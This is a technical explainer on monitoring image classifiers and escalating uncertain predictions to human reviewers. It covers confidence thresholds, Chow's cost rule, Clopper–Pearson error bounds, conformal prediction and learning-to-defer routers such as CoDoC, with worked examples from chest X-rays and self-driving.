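*SelfOracle*, a monitor for self-driving software, comes closer to predicting actual mistakes. It raises an alarm when the level of anomaly in the camera images passes a threshold. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), signs of trouble appeared up to six seconds before the car misbehaved, and *SelfOracle* predicted misbehaviour better and raised fewer false alarms than DeepRoad, an earlier method. The paper cautions that disturbances on the test tracks were designed to grow steadily. A child running out from behind a parked van would appear without this build-up. Six seconds is also much less than the 40 some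 inattentive drivers needed in the simulator study Kuhn cites.

More recent tests give little reason to expect reconstruction error alone to identify wrong predictions. Shin and Kim tried a related method that reconstructs an image's features instead of its pixels. Its AUROC for detecting wrong predictions was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four networks, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the confidence score. Combining the two scores made the ranking worse than confidence alone in six of eight cases.

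### A second network as a check

Two separately trained networks often make different mistakes, so disagreement between them can warn of an error even without confidence scores. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Arguing Machines* on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet-50 to make the predictions and VGG-16 to check them. The networks predicted different classes for 11,645 photographs, or 23.3%, and the experiment assumed that a person would classify all of these correctly.

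The table gives two error rates. Top-1 error is the share of predictions in which the most probable class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share in which the correct class is not among the five most probable.

| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| Both networks combined, no human | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Human classifies a random 23.3% | 19.3% | 6.2% |
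| Human classifies the disagreements | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Disagreement between the networks was clearly better than chance at flagging errors, but it missed many. ResNet-50's most probable class was wrong on about 12,600 photographs, and VGG-16 disagreed with it on about 7,270 of those. On the other 5,330, VGG-16 chose the same wrong class. If both networks label a wolf "husky", for example, the prediction is accepted and no person sees the photograph. These shared errors made up about 14% of the accepted predictions. The two networks were trained on the same photographs and had similar designs, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A checker trained on different images would probably share fewer of them.

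The drop to 2.8% also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the person misclassified one in ten of the 11,645 photographs, the top-5 error would be just over 5%. Fridman and colleagues also did not test sending the person the 23.3% of photographs with the lowest confidence instead. That comparison matters because confidence was a better indicator of errors than disagreement in the thyroid study.

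They also tested the idea on Tesla's Autopilot, whose internal workings they could not inspect. A CNN computed its own steering angle from video, and the monitor added up the differences between that angle and Autopilot's over one second. The monitor predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether Autopilot would disengage in the next five seconds, either because the driver took over or because the system handed back control. The test drew equally on periods with and without a disengagement, but the recordings contained only 6,500 disengagements in 420 hours, or about one every four minutes. If the 9.6% error rate applied equally to both kinds of period, about four in five of the seconds the monitor flagged in real driving would be false alarms.

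### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish between novelty detection, which looks for images from classes the network never learned, and failure prediction, which looks for mistakes on familiar kinds of image. A monitor can be excellent at detecting novelty but poor at predicting failures.

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 images, of which 9,500 are familiar and 500 come from a new camera. It misclassifies 475 of the familiar images (5%) and 200 of those from the new camera (40%). A perfect detector of unfamiliar images flags exactly the 500 from the new camera. It catches 200 of the 675 errors and sends reviewers 300 images that the network had classified correctly. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting unfamiliar images but only 0.63 for detecting errors.

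The monitor misses the 475 errors on familiar images because those images resemble the training images. For example, a blurred 3 that looks like an 8 is close to thousands of training images of both digits. A low confidence score is more likely to reveal the error.

Shin and Kim report results for two distances designed to detect unfamiliar images. On ViT-B/16, the distance to the nearest training images in the full feature space had an AUROC of 0.49 for detecting errors, no better than chance. The Mahalanobis distance, a widely used statistical distance, had an AUROC of 0.42, so more often than not it rated a wrong prediction as safer than a correct one. On ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.81, still below confidence at 0.85.

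Confidence has the opposite weakness, as the network that labelled clothing as digits showed. In tests by Henzinger and colleagues, a confidence threshold did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few of the classes it was tested on, which is the situation they designed the box monitor for.

Some experiments count every unfamiliar image as an error, which blurs the distinction between unfamiliar and misclassified images. Henriksson and colleagues did this when they tested confidence on a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, using images from another collection as the unfamiliar ones. The two collections share some classes, including certain animals and vehicles, so the test counted an image of one of those animals as a mistake even if the network recognised it correctly.

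The quality of the network affects both tasks. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) found that monitors detected unfamiliar images better when the underlying network was more accurate. It also found that a monitor could have a higher AUROC and still miss more unfamiliar images at a strict threshold, and it suggests that safety-critical systems should usually give priority to reducing those misses. A team that retrains its network therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the monitor's code has not changed.

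A detector of unfamiliar images can be useful even if it predicts individual errors poorly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers can treat frequent unseen patterns as a sign that the images have shifted and the network may need updating. If the detector's warnings rose suddenly after a hospital installed a new scanner, the hospital would have reason to call an engineer, though the radiologists' queue could still depend mainly on the confidence score.

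## Where should the threshold for asking a human be set?

In the X-ray example, the hospital set its threshold at a confidence of 0.90. At 0.60, the system would have filed the patient with pneumonia as "normal", while at 0.99 the radiologist would have received many more images of healthy people. The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does, how much work a review takes and how often the reviewer is wrong. A hospital that can't quantify the harm and the work can instead set a maximum error rate or a maximum number of reviews.

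### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

The cost rule comes from early research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out how such a machine could minimize the expected cost of its decisions. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

Let $p$ be the probability that the network's prediction is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision, $c$ the cost of a review and $h$ the probability that the reviewer misjudges the same image. Accepting the prediction costs $pL$ on average. Escalating it costs $c + hL$, because the hospital pays for the review and a reviewer's mistake does as much harm as the network's. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

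$$pL > c + hL, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{L} + h$$

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 units, a review carries a loss of 2, and the reviewer is wrong on 1% of these images. The system should then escalate when the error probability exceeds 0.02 + 0.01, or 3%, which means a confidence below 97%. If the reviewer is wrong on 10% of the images, the error probability must exceed 12%, so the confidence threshold drops to 88%. For an image with a confidence of 92%, accepting the prediction has an expected loss of 8 units. Escalating it has an expected loss of 3 units with the better reviewer and 12 with the worse one.

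Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, summarise the original rule as rejecting an observation when its highest class probability is below a threshold that depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. The rule had no separate term for the reviewer's mistakes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, considers both the reviewer's effectiveness and the cost of the review when deciding which scanned documents a person should check.

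The value of $h$ must be measured on the images that the monitor escalates, which are usually harder than average. A radiologist who misjudges 1% of all X-rays may misjudge far more of these. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives a simple test that ignores costs: escalating a group of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on that group. In the earlier example with 10,000 images, the network correctly classified 73% of the escalated ones, so a reviewer who is right on more than 73% of them would improve accuracy. Yu and colleagues studied a model that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether a river is too warm for salmon. In one of their tests, the model was right on 93% of the escalated days, so a reviewer with 90% accuracy made the results worse and one with 95% accuracy improved them.

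The rule also needs accurate error probabilities. Suppose a network is right on only 92% of the images to which it assigns a confidence of 0.98. With a threshold of 97%, the system accepts those predictions at an average cost of 8 units, when a review would have cost 3. Temperature scaling can therefore make a large difference here, even though it barely changes how a monitor ranks images. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are never available in practice, and instead derives thresholds from the measured trade-off between detected cases and false alarms.

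### Different costs for misses and false alarms

A missed pneumonia usually does more harm than a needless alarm. Yu and colleagues use illustrative penalties of 100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With these penalties and a reviewer who is always right, the system should escalate a negative prediction when its error probability exceeds 1/100, and a positive one when it exceeds 1/3.

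With these costs, a network that distinguishes only "normal" from "pneumonia" could file an X-ray as normal if the probability of pneumonia was at most 1%, and report pneumonia without a review if it was at least 67%. The radiologist would read everything in between. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the same arrangement of two thresholds with a review zone between them, and shows that the zone disappears when the cost of a review is too high. In this example, it disappears at about 2.9 units per review. The policy with the lowest cost is then to report pneumonia without a review whenever its probability exceeds 2.9%.

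Reviewer mistakes affect the two thresholds very differently. If the reviewer is wrong with probability $h$ whether or not the patient is ill, and $q$ is the probability of pneumonia, a review costs on average

$$c + h\left(q\,L_{\text{miss}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{alarm}}\right)$$

With $h$ = 0.05, the limit for a "normal" prediction rises only from 1% to 1.2%, but the system should no longer escalate any "pneumonia" prediction. If the probability of pneumonia is 60%, accepting the alarm has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 units. The expected loss from a review is about 4.1 units, mainly because the reviewer might dismiss a real case.

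A more elaborate estimate of the error probability doesn't necessarily lower the total cost. Yu and colleagues trained a small model to estimate it from six kinds of signal. The model ranked errors slightly better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. Even so, its total cost was 0.567 units per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule, and it sent 44% of days to a reviewer instead of 31%. Because a miss had such a high cost, the model had to detect risks of around 1%, but it was trained on only 1,195 labelled days, about 8% of them errors. When they repeated the comparison with 12 different prediction models, the elaborate estimate beat Chow's rule on six.

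### Setting a maximum error rate

The cost of an error is often hard to compare with the cost of asking a human. A missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time have no common unit, and Geifman and El-Yaniv ask readers to imagine putting a price on the disengagement of an autopilot. The alternative to setting costs is to fix the highest acceptable selective risk and accept as many predictions as that limit allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that both approaches lead to a threshold on each image's error probability and differ only in the threshold's value.

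A limit on selective risk applies to the average error probability of the accepted predictions. Suppose the error probability is 0.5% for each of 90 images and 5.5% for each of ten others. The average over all 100 is 1%, so a system with a 1% limit can accept all of them. The cost rule, which applies its 3% limit to each image, would escalate the ten riskier ones.

The true selective risk is unknown, so engineers estimate it on calibration images, which are labelled images that they kept out of training. Suppose a threshold accepts 846 of these and 15 of the predictions are wrong. The observed error rate is 1.8%, but another sample might have contained 10 errors or 25. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this. For $k$ errors among $m$ accepted images, the bound $b$ is the solution of

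$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $b$. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the bound for 15 errors in 846 images is about 2.7%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would have 15 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

Testing many thresholds also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure corrects for this. It sorts the calibration images by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and computes the bound for the images above it. If the bound is below the target, the procedure lowers the threshold to accept more images; otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 images take 13 steps. The procedure computes each bound with $\delta$ divided by the number of steps, so the chance that any of them is too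 low is at most $\delta$.

They ran the procedure with $\delta$ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% error target, the system accepted 79% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. On harder tasks, it left far more images for people to review. It accepted only 21% of images on CIFAR-100 with a 2% target. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 accepted 26% of photographs with a 2% target and 65% with a 10% target. The observed error rate stayed below the bound in every test.

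### A complete example: *ShiftGuard*

*ShiftGuard* applied the same kind of bound with much less calibration data. It trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and set aside 1,000 others for calibration. It then tested five scores (confidence, entropy, a distance between features, and two combinations of these), each at 21 thresholds and with 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration images, which makes 315 rules. Each rule used a $\delta$ of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016, so that all 315 bounds would hold together with 95% probability.

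For a 5% target error rate among accepted predictions, the selected entropy threshold accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration images, 15 of which the network had misclassified. Correcting for 315 rules raised the upper bound on this error rate from about 2.7% to 4.03%, still below the target. No looser entropy threshold met the target. On 10,000 test images, the system accepted 84.82% of the predictions, and 2.05% of those were wrong, compared with 7.08% for the network alone. Reviewers would have received the other 1,518 images, about a third of which the network had misclassified.

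The observed rate of 2.05% is less than half the target because the bound is conservative by design. With a 10% target, the system could have accepted every prediction, since the network was wrong on only 7.08% of the test images. But the calibration sample was too small to establish that the error rate was below 10%, so the procedure still escalated 6% of the test images.

Less calibration data meant lower coverage, especially for the weaker scores. The table shows the coverage on the test images for the 5% target.

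| Calibration images | Entropy | Entropy, confidence and distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.84% | None certified | None certified |
| 500 | 80.56% | 67.67% | None certified |
| 1,000 | 84.82% | 80.61% | 61.96% |

"None certified" means that no threshold passed, so the system would escalate every image.

*ShiftGuard* has a single author and covers one training run on one collection of small photographs. Another run could change the order of scores that were almost equal, such as confidence and entropy. Despite the paper's name, the experiment included no shifted images.

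### Strict limits need a lot of data

Even a perfect result on the calibration images leaves some uncertainty. Lonkar stresses that the upper bound on the error rate stays above zero after zero observed errors. With $k$ = 0, the Clopper–Pearson equation reduces to

$$(1-b)^m = \delta$$

To certify an error rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, engineers need $m = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$, or about 3,000 accepted calibration images with no errors. A 1% limit takes 299 images, a 5% limit takes 59, and a 0.01% limit takes about 30,000. These figures apply to one threshold chosen in advance. With a correction for 315 rules like the one in *ShiftGuard*, the 0.1% limit would take about 8,700 images.

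If the network makes one error among the accepted images, showing that its error rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 images instead of about 3,000. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the 3,000-image test, which allows no errors.

Testing requires even more images when the condition is rare. To show that the system classifies fewer than 0.1% of pneumonia patients as "normal", a hospital needs to test it on about 3,000 X-rays of patients with pneumonia and find no misses. If 1% of its patients have pneumonia, the hospital would have to collect and label about 300,000 X-rays to find that many, unless it searched specifically for confirmed cases.

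More calibration data doesn't help if the monitor ranks some errors among the safest predictions. In *ShiftGuard*, the half of the test images with the lowest entropy still contained eight errors, a rate of 0.16%. Meeting a 0.1% limit would have meant escalating more than half of the images. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a second network, trained to recognise images on which the first gives little probability to the correct class. On photographs of clothing, the second network rejected 37% of the images, and the error rate on the rest fell from 12% to 3.3%. A hospital with the same results would have to review more than a third of its images, and over 3% of the remaining predictions would still be wrong.

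### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible classes for each image, and the system can escalate the image when the set contains more than one class. Engineers compute a score for each calibration image, usually one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class. They then sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the allowed miss rate. For 999 images and a miss rate of 5%, this is the 950th smallest score.

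Suppose that score is 0.80. The set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20. The first X-ray, with probabilities of 0.67 for "normal", 0.24 for "pneumonia" and 0.09 for "collapsed lung", gets the set "normal or pneumonia", so the system escalates it. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gets only "normal", so the system accepts that prediction. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) escalates every case whose set does not contain exactly one class. That includes cases with an empty set, which can occur when a network spreads the probability over so many classes that none reaches the cutoff.

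The sets contain the correct class for at least 95% of new images on average, but the error rate among accepted predictions can still exceed 5%. Suppose a network with two classes processes 10,000 images, and the sets miss the correct class on 500 of them. If 4,000 sets contain both classes, those sets can't miss, so all 500 misses are among the 6,000 accepted predictions, which gives an error rate of 8.3%. A hospital that wants to limit the error rate among accepted predictions should therefore use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which applies to that rate directly.

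The same paper calculates how much a review can cost before conformal escalation becomes more expensive than an automatic system with a well-chosen threshold. For example, suppose the automatic system's errors cost 600 units per 1,000 images. If conformal escalation reduces this to 200 units by sending 100 of the images to reviewers, it saves 400 units, so each review can cost up to 4 units. Mistakes by the reviewers would reduce the saving and lower this limit.

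### What the guarantees assume

Both methods assume that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires independent draws from one population. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means the order of the images carries no information. *ShiftGuard* also had to fix the network, the scores and the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.

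The 95% means something different in each method. A Clopper–Pearson bound holds for at least 95% of possible calibration samples, so if 100 hospitals each calibrated their own system, about five at most should have a true error rate above their bound. In conformal prediction, the sets contain the correct class 95% of the time on average, across both new images and possible calibration samples, so one hospital's sets may contain it somewhat less often.

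A new scanner or a different group of patients can make the assumption false even if the software stays the same. This is probably why, on images from another collection, the thyroid ensemble made far more wrong biopsy recommendations than its thresholds were meant to allow. Even a correctly calculated limit is not guaranteed to hold for the new images.

Yu and colleagues tested a fallback for this situation that sets the estimated probability of error to at least 50% when a case is far from the training data. This triggers a review whenever an error costs more than twice as much as the review. When they moved the model to ten other river stations, the fallback escalated every case. It had the lowest cost at eight of them, but only if the reviewers were always right and had unlimited time. The fallback also can't detect a shift that changes what the measurements mean but leaves them looking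 normal.

An average can hide serious failures even when the data haven't shifted. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a system can output the set "normal" for everyone, and that set will contain the correct class for 99% of patients while missing every case of pneumonia. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* uses Mondrian conformal prediction, which addresses this by calibrating each class separately.

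The same can happen with groups of patients. Suppose 5% of the accepted X-rays show children, and the network is wrong on 40% of them but on only 1.5% of the adults' X-rays. The overall error rate is 3.4%, which meets a 5% limit. The hospital could calibrate separately for children, but for the 5% limit it would need at least 59 labelled X-rays of children that were accepted, with no errors among them.

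### A fixed number of reviews

In many hospitals, the number of radiologists on duty limits escalations more than any cost calculation does. Chow considered how to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate, which here is the share of cases passed to a human. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) treats this as the natural approach when the cost of a review can't be stated precisely and the main limit is how fast people can review cases.

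To minimize errors, reviewers should get the images the network is most likely to misclassify. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, with two classes and well-calibrated probabilities, these are the images whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. When errors have unequal costs, Yu and colleagues rank cases by how much a review is expected to reduce the total cost. The table applies their costs of 100, 3 and 1 to four invented X-rays and assumes a perfect reviewer.

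| X-ray | Prediction | Probability of pneumonia | Expected cost if accepted | Saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | 5% | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| B | Normal | 2% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| C | Pneumonia | 55% | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| D | Pneumonia | 70% | 0.90 | −0.10 |

A radiologist with time for two X-rays should read A and B, which saves 5 units. Reading C and D, the two closest to 0.5, saves only 0.25. Even with time for all four, the radiologist should skip D, because reviewing it costs more than it is expected to save.

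Each additional review tends to find fewer errors. *ShiftGuard* reports counts that show how quickly this happens when the system escalates the highest-entropy images.

| Images reviewed out of 10,000 | Silent errors left | Reviews per additional error found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 708 | – |
| 1,000 | 281 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 5.5 |
| 3,000 | 43 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 57 |

The cost rule determines how many images to review. With an error cost of 100, a review cost of 2 and a reviewer who is wrong on 1% of the images, reviewing is worthwhile if it finds at least one network error in every 33 images. Going from 2,000 to 3,000 reviews meets this standard, but the next 2,000 cost more than they save on average. If the hospital has staff for only 1,000 reviews, it can use the same table to estimate the benefit of hiring another radiologist. The next 1,000 reviews would find 183 more errors.

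To use a review budget exactly, the system has to wait until it has a whole batch of images to rank. A hospital can do this overnight with routine X-rays, but a car or a weapon detector has to apply a threshold to each image as it arrives. A threshold that escalates 150 images on an average day will escalate more on a busy one, or when the images change in a way that lowers the network's confidence. Raising the limit on error probability would shorten the queue, but the system would accept riskier predictions on the reviewers' busiest days.

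## How can a system learn which cases a human judges better?

A confidence threshold sends reviewers the images on which the network is most likely to be wrong. This works well if reviewers are equally reliable on every image, but if their reliability varies, the least confident predictions may not be the best ones to escalate.

Suppose a hospital's X-rays fall into two groups of equal size, and the radiologists have time to review half of them.

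| | Network right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 75% |
| Group B | 90% | 99% |

If the network is well calibrated, its confidence is about 0.80 in group A and 0.90 in group B, so a confidence threshold sends group A to the radiologist. The radiologist is right on 75% of group A and the network on 90% of group B, for an overall accuracy of 82.5%, below the 85% the network would reach alone. If group B goes to the radiologist instead, the network is right on 80% of group A and the radiologist on 99% of group B. Overall accuracy is then 89.5%, above both the network's 85% and the 87% the radiologist would reach by reading every image.

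Selective risk favors the wrong policy here because it leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. It is 10% when the system escalates group A and 20% when it escalates group B. The confidence score ranks the network's errors correctly, since group A contains twice as many, but the radiologist is even less accurate on those images. The cost rule that grew out of Chow's work can account for this if the hospital estimates the reviewer's error rate separately for each group.

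A human can do much better than the network even on images where the network is fairly confident. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) point out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the expert may have information the network lacks. In this example, group B might contain the patients with an older X-ray on file.

### Counting the errors of the whole system

Learning to defer means training a system to send each case to the network or the human, whichever is more likely to judge it correctly. A component called the router makes this choice. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) credit Madras and colleagues with the first such framework, in 2018. Earlier methods applied a fixed penalty to every deferral, regardless of how accurate the expert was.

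Each training example consists of an image $x$, its correct class $y$ and the reviewer's answer $m$. The network predicts $f(x)$. The router outputs $r(x) = 0$ to accept that prediction and $r(x) = 1$ to defer to the reviewer. The system's loss is its overall error rate:

$$L(f,r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. The network's mistakes count only on accepted images, and the reviewer's only on deferred ones.

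The router can change the result only where either the network or the human is right, but not both. Suppose that on 1,000 X-rays, the network and the radiologist are both right on 800, only the network is right on 60, only the radiologist is right on 110, and both are wrong on 30. The network alone makes 140 errors and the radiologist alone makes 90. A perfect router would make 30 errors, and the worst possible router would make 200.

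A real router has to route each image before anyone knows the correct class. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule is to defer when the reviewer's probability of being right about an image is at least as high as the probability of the most likely class. Adding a cost for each review turns this into the cost rule described earlier.

### A smooth substitute for the loss

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The system's loss provides no such direction, because a tiny change in the weights usually alters no decision. The loss stays flat until an image switches from "accept" to "defer", then jumps. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), these jumps make it computationally intractable to minimise the loss directly for most kinds of model.

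Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the real loss. A surrogate is consistent if fully minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the real loss. Mao and colleagues credit Mozannar and Sontag with the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer.

The method gives the network one additional output, "defer", next to its ordinary classes. Softmax then divides the probability among all of them. If $P_y$ is the output for the correct class and $P_\perp$ the output for "defer", the surrogate for one image is

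$$-\ln P_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\ln P_\perp$$

The first term is the usual classifier loss, which falls as the output for the correct class rises. The second term applies only if the reviewer was right, and it falls as the "defer" output rises. Because the outputs must add up to one, training lowers the "defer" output on images the reviewer got wrong.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at

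$$P_y = \frac{\eta_y}{1+a}, \qquad P_\perp = \frac{a}{1+a}$$

where $\eta_y$ is the probability that class $y$ is correct and $a$ is the probability that the reviewer is right. In group A, the top class gets 0.80/1.75, or 0.46, and "defer" gets 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, so the system accepts the prediction. In group B, the values are 0.45 and 0.50, so it defers. An output of 0.46 does not mean that the network is right 46% of the time. Dividing it by $1 - P_\perp$ recovers the original 0.80.

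### Training together or in two stages

A simpler approach trains the classifier as usual, trains a second model to estimate how likely the reviewer is to be right, and compares that estimate with the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier can't adapt to the reviewer, so it may use much of its limited capacity on images that the reviewer would handle anyway.

They tested this on artificial data with two groups, using models that could separate the classes only with a flat boundary. The simulated expert was as accurate as possible on one group. A classifier trained on everything may fit neither group well, while one trained together with the router can concentrate on the group where the expert is weak. Over 200 random trials, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average, but the two methods performed equally well unless the classifier ignored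 training examples the expert had got right.

On photographs, joint training had a smaller advantage and needed more human work. The CIFAR-10H collection contains about fifty people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and Mozannar and Sontag drew from these to simulate one average annotator. They used the annotator's answers on only 5,000 images, then trained a model to estimate which of 50,000 other images the annotator would mislabel.

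| Method | System accuracy | Images sent to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator alone | 95.2% | 100% |
| Comparing confidences | 95.1% | 21% |
| Joint training | 96.3% | 48% |

Joint training needed about 23 more reviews for each additional error it avoided. The extra reviews are worthwhile at the costs used earlier, 100 units for an error and 2 for a review. A hospital short of radiologists might prefer to compare confidences, which roughly matched the annotator's accuracy with a fifth of the reviews.

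Many hospitals buy their networks and can't retrain them. The two-stage form of learning to defer suits this situation. As *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes it, engineers first train the predictor and then train a router with a loss that depends on the predictor's answers. With one reviewer and no charge for reviews, one version of this loss is

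$$-\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]\ln R_0 - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\ln R_1$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the router's probabilities of accepting and deferring. An X-ray that both judge wrongly adds nothing to the loss, and one that both judge correctly pulls the router towards an even split. The router therefore learns its preferences from the cases where only one of them is right. The price of this flexibility is that the network can no longer specialise in the images that the reviewer finds difficult.

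### CoDoC

CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, is a router of this kind from Google DeepMind and Google Research. It needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 (certainly no disease) and 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) report in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that a few hundred cases are typically enough and that CoDoC does not need the images.

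From these cases, CoDoC estimates how accurate the AI and clinicians are at each score. If clinicians were right on 90% of past cases with scores around 0.4 and the AI on only 70%, CoDoC would defer new cases with similar scores to a clinician. In practice, it accepts the AI's answer at very low and very high scores and defers in the middle. This resembles using two thresholds with a review zone between them, except that the clinicians' record helps determine where the zone lies.

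The main test used past mammograms from the United Kingdom, where two clinicians read each examination and arbitration settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this procedure without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis triage, it reduced false positives by 5–15% at the same rate of missed cases, but only for three of five commercial AI systems.

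All of these results come from simulations on historical records. The clinicians had read the images during their normal work, so the study could not measure how they would read a queue containing only the deferred cases. That would require a prospective trial. Dvijotham and Cemgil call their research purely theoretical.

The small amount of input also limits what CoDoC can learn. In the two-group example, it could in principle learn to defer group B, because the groups have different scores. If both groups had the same score, CoDoC would have to treat them alike, even if radiologists were excellent on one and poor on the other.

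### Real readings of 324 chest X-rays

Researchers often test learning to defer with simulated experts, because few image collections include human answers. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was always right if the patient had a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays instead. Up to ten radiologists had estimated the probability of various findings, with and without an AI tool's output. The experiment covered the 14 findings that the AI had also assessed. Sun and colleagues describe it as the first test of learning to defer on medical images with human readings, although CoDoC had already used clinicians' recorded opinions.

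Classic deferral, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was right on 92.0% of the findings, the same as the AI alone. When Sun and colleagues added the option of sending a case to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38.2% of cases. They repeated the comparison on two larger collections, which the table includes.

| Collection | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Classic deferral | Deferral with optional guidance |
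|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR (324 X-rays) | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The "radiologist" in the small collection is a composite: Sun and colleagues pooled readings from different radiologists, who had read different images, because there was too little data to train a separate router for each. A pooled reading tends to be more accurate than one radiologist's, but a hospital would normally send a deferred case to whoever is on duty. Pooling also hides differences between radiologists that a router might otherwise use.

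The two larger collections provide weaker support than their size suggests, because they contain real human labels but no readings with AI assistance. Sun and colleagues therefore simulated both the AI and the AI-guided radiologist by reversing correct labels at a rate that depended on the finding. The results show that the router can exploit differences between findings when they exist, but not how much real radiologists gain from guidance, which also depends on how AI advice changes a reader's judgement.

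A router given only the finding in question, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, also reached the best result of 97.5% on the 324 X-rays. Adding general image features lowered that to 94.4%. Because the simpler router used no information about the individual patient, a hospital could write it down as a list of 14 findings with the preferred reader for each.

This also changes what the 38.2% means. The study scores each finding separately, and a router whose only input is the finding defers the same findings on every X-ray. A radiologist would still have to open all 324 images, but would have fewer questions to answer about each.

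The failure of classic deferral is harder to explain. The AI and the unaided radiologists were about equally accurate overall but differed on individual findings, so a router that knew the finding should have improved accuracy at least a little. Sun and colleagues suggest that the router overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a small dataset. But a router that only chooses between two readers for each of 14 findings has little capacity to overfit, so the difference between 92.0% and 97.5% needs to be confirmed on new data.

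### More experts can make the network worse

A hospital has many radiologists, and a router could choose the best one for each image. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that systems trained with the usual surrogate loss often perform worse when another expert is added. An ideal system would never do worse, because it could ignore the new expert.

That surrogate adds a separate "defer" output for each expert. All outputs must still sum to one, so every competent expert takes probability away from the classes. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.80 and its rival 0.20. With one expert who is right 75% of the time, the two classes' outputs are 0.46 and 0.11. With 20 such experts, they shrink to 0.05 and 0.01. The correct class still ranks first in theory, but a small training error can reverse the order. The classifier then underfits, meaning it fails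 to learn patterns in its training data.

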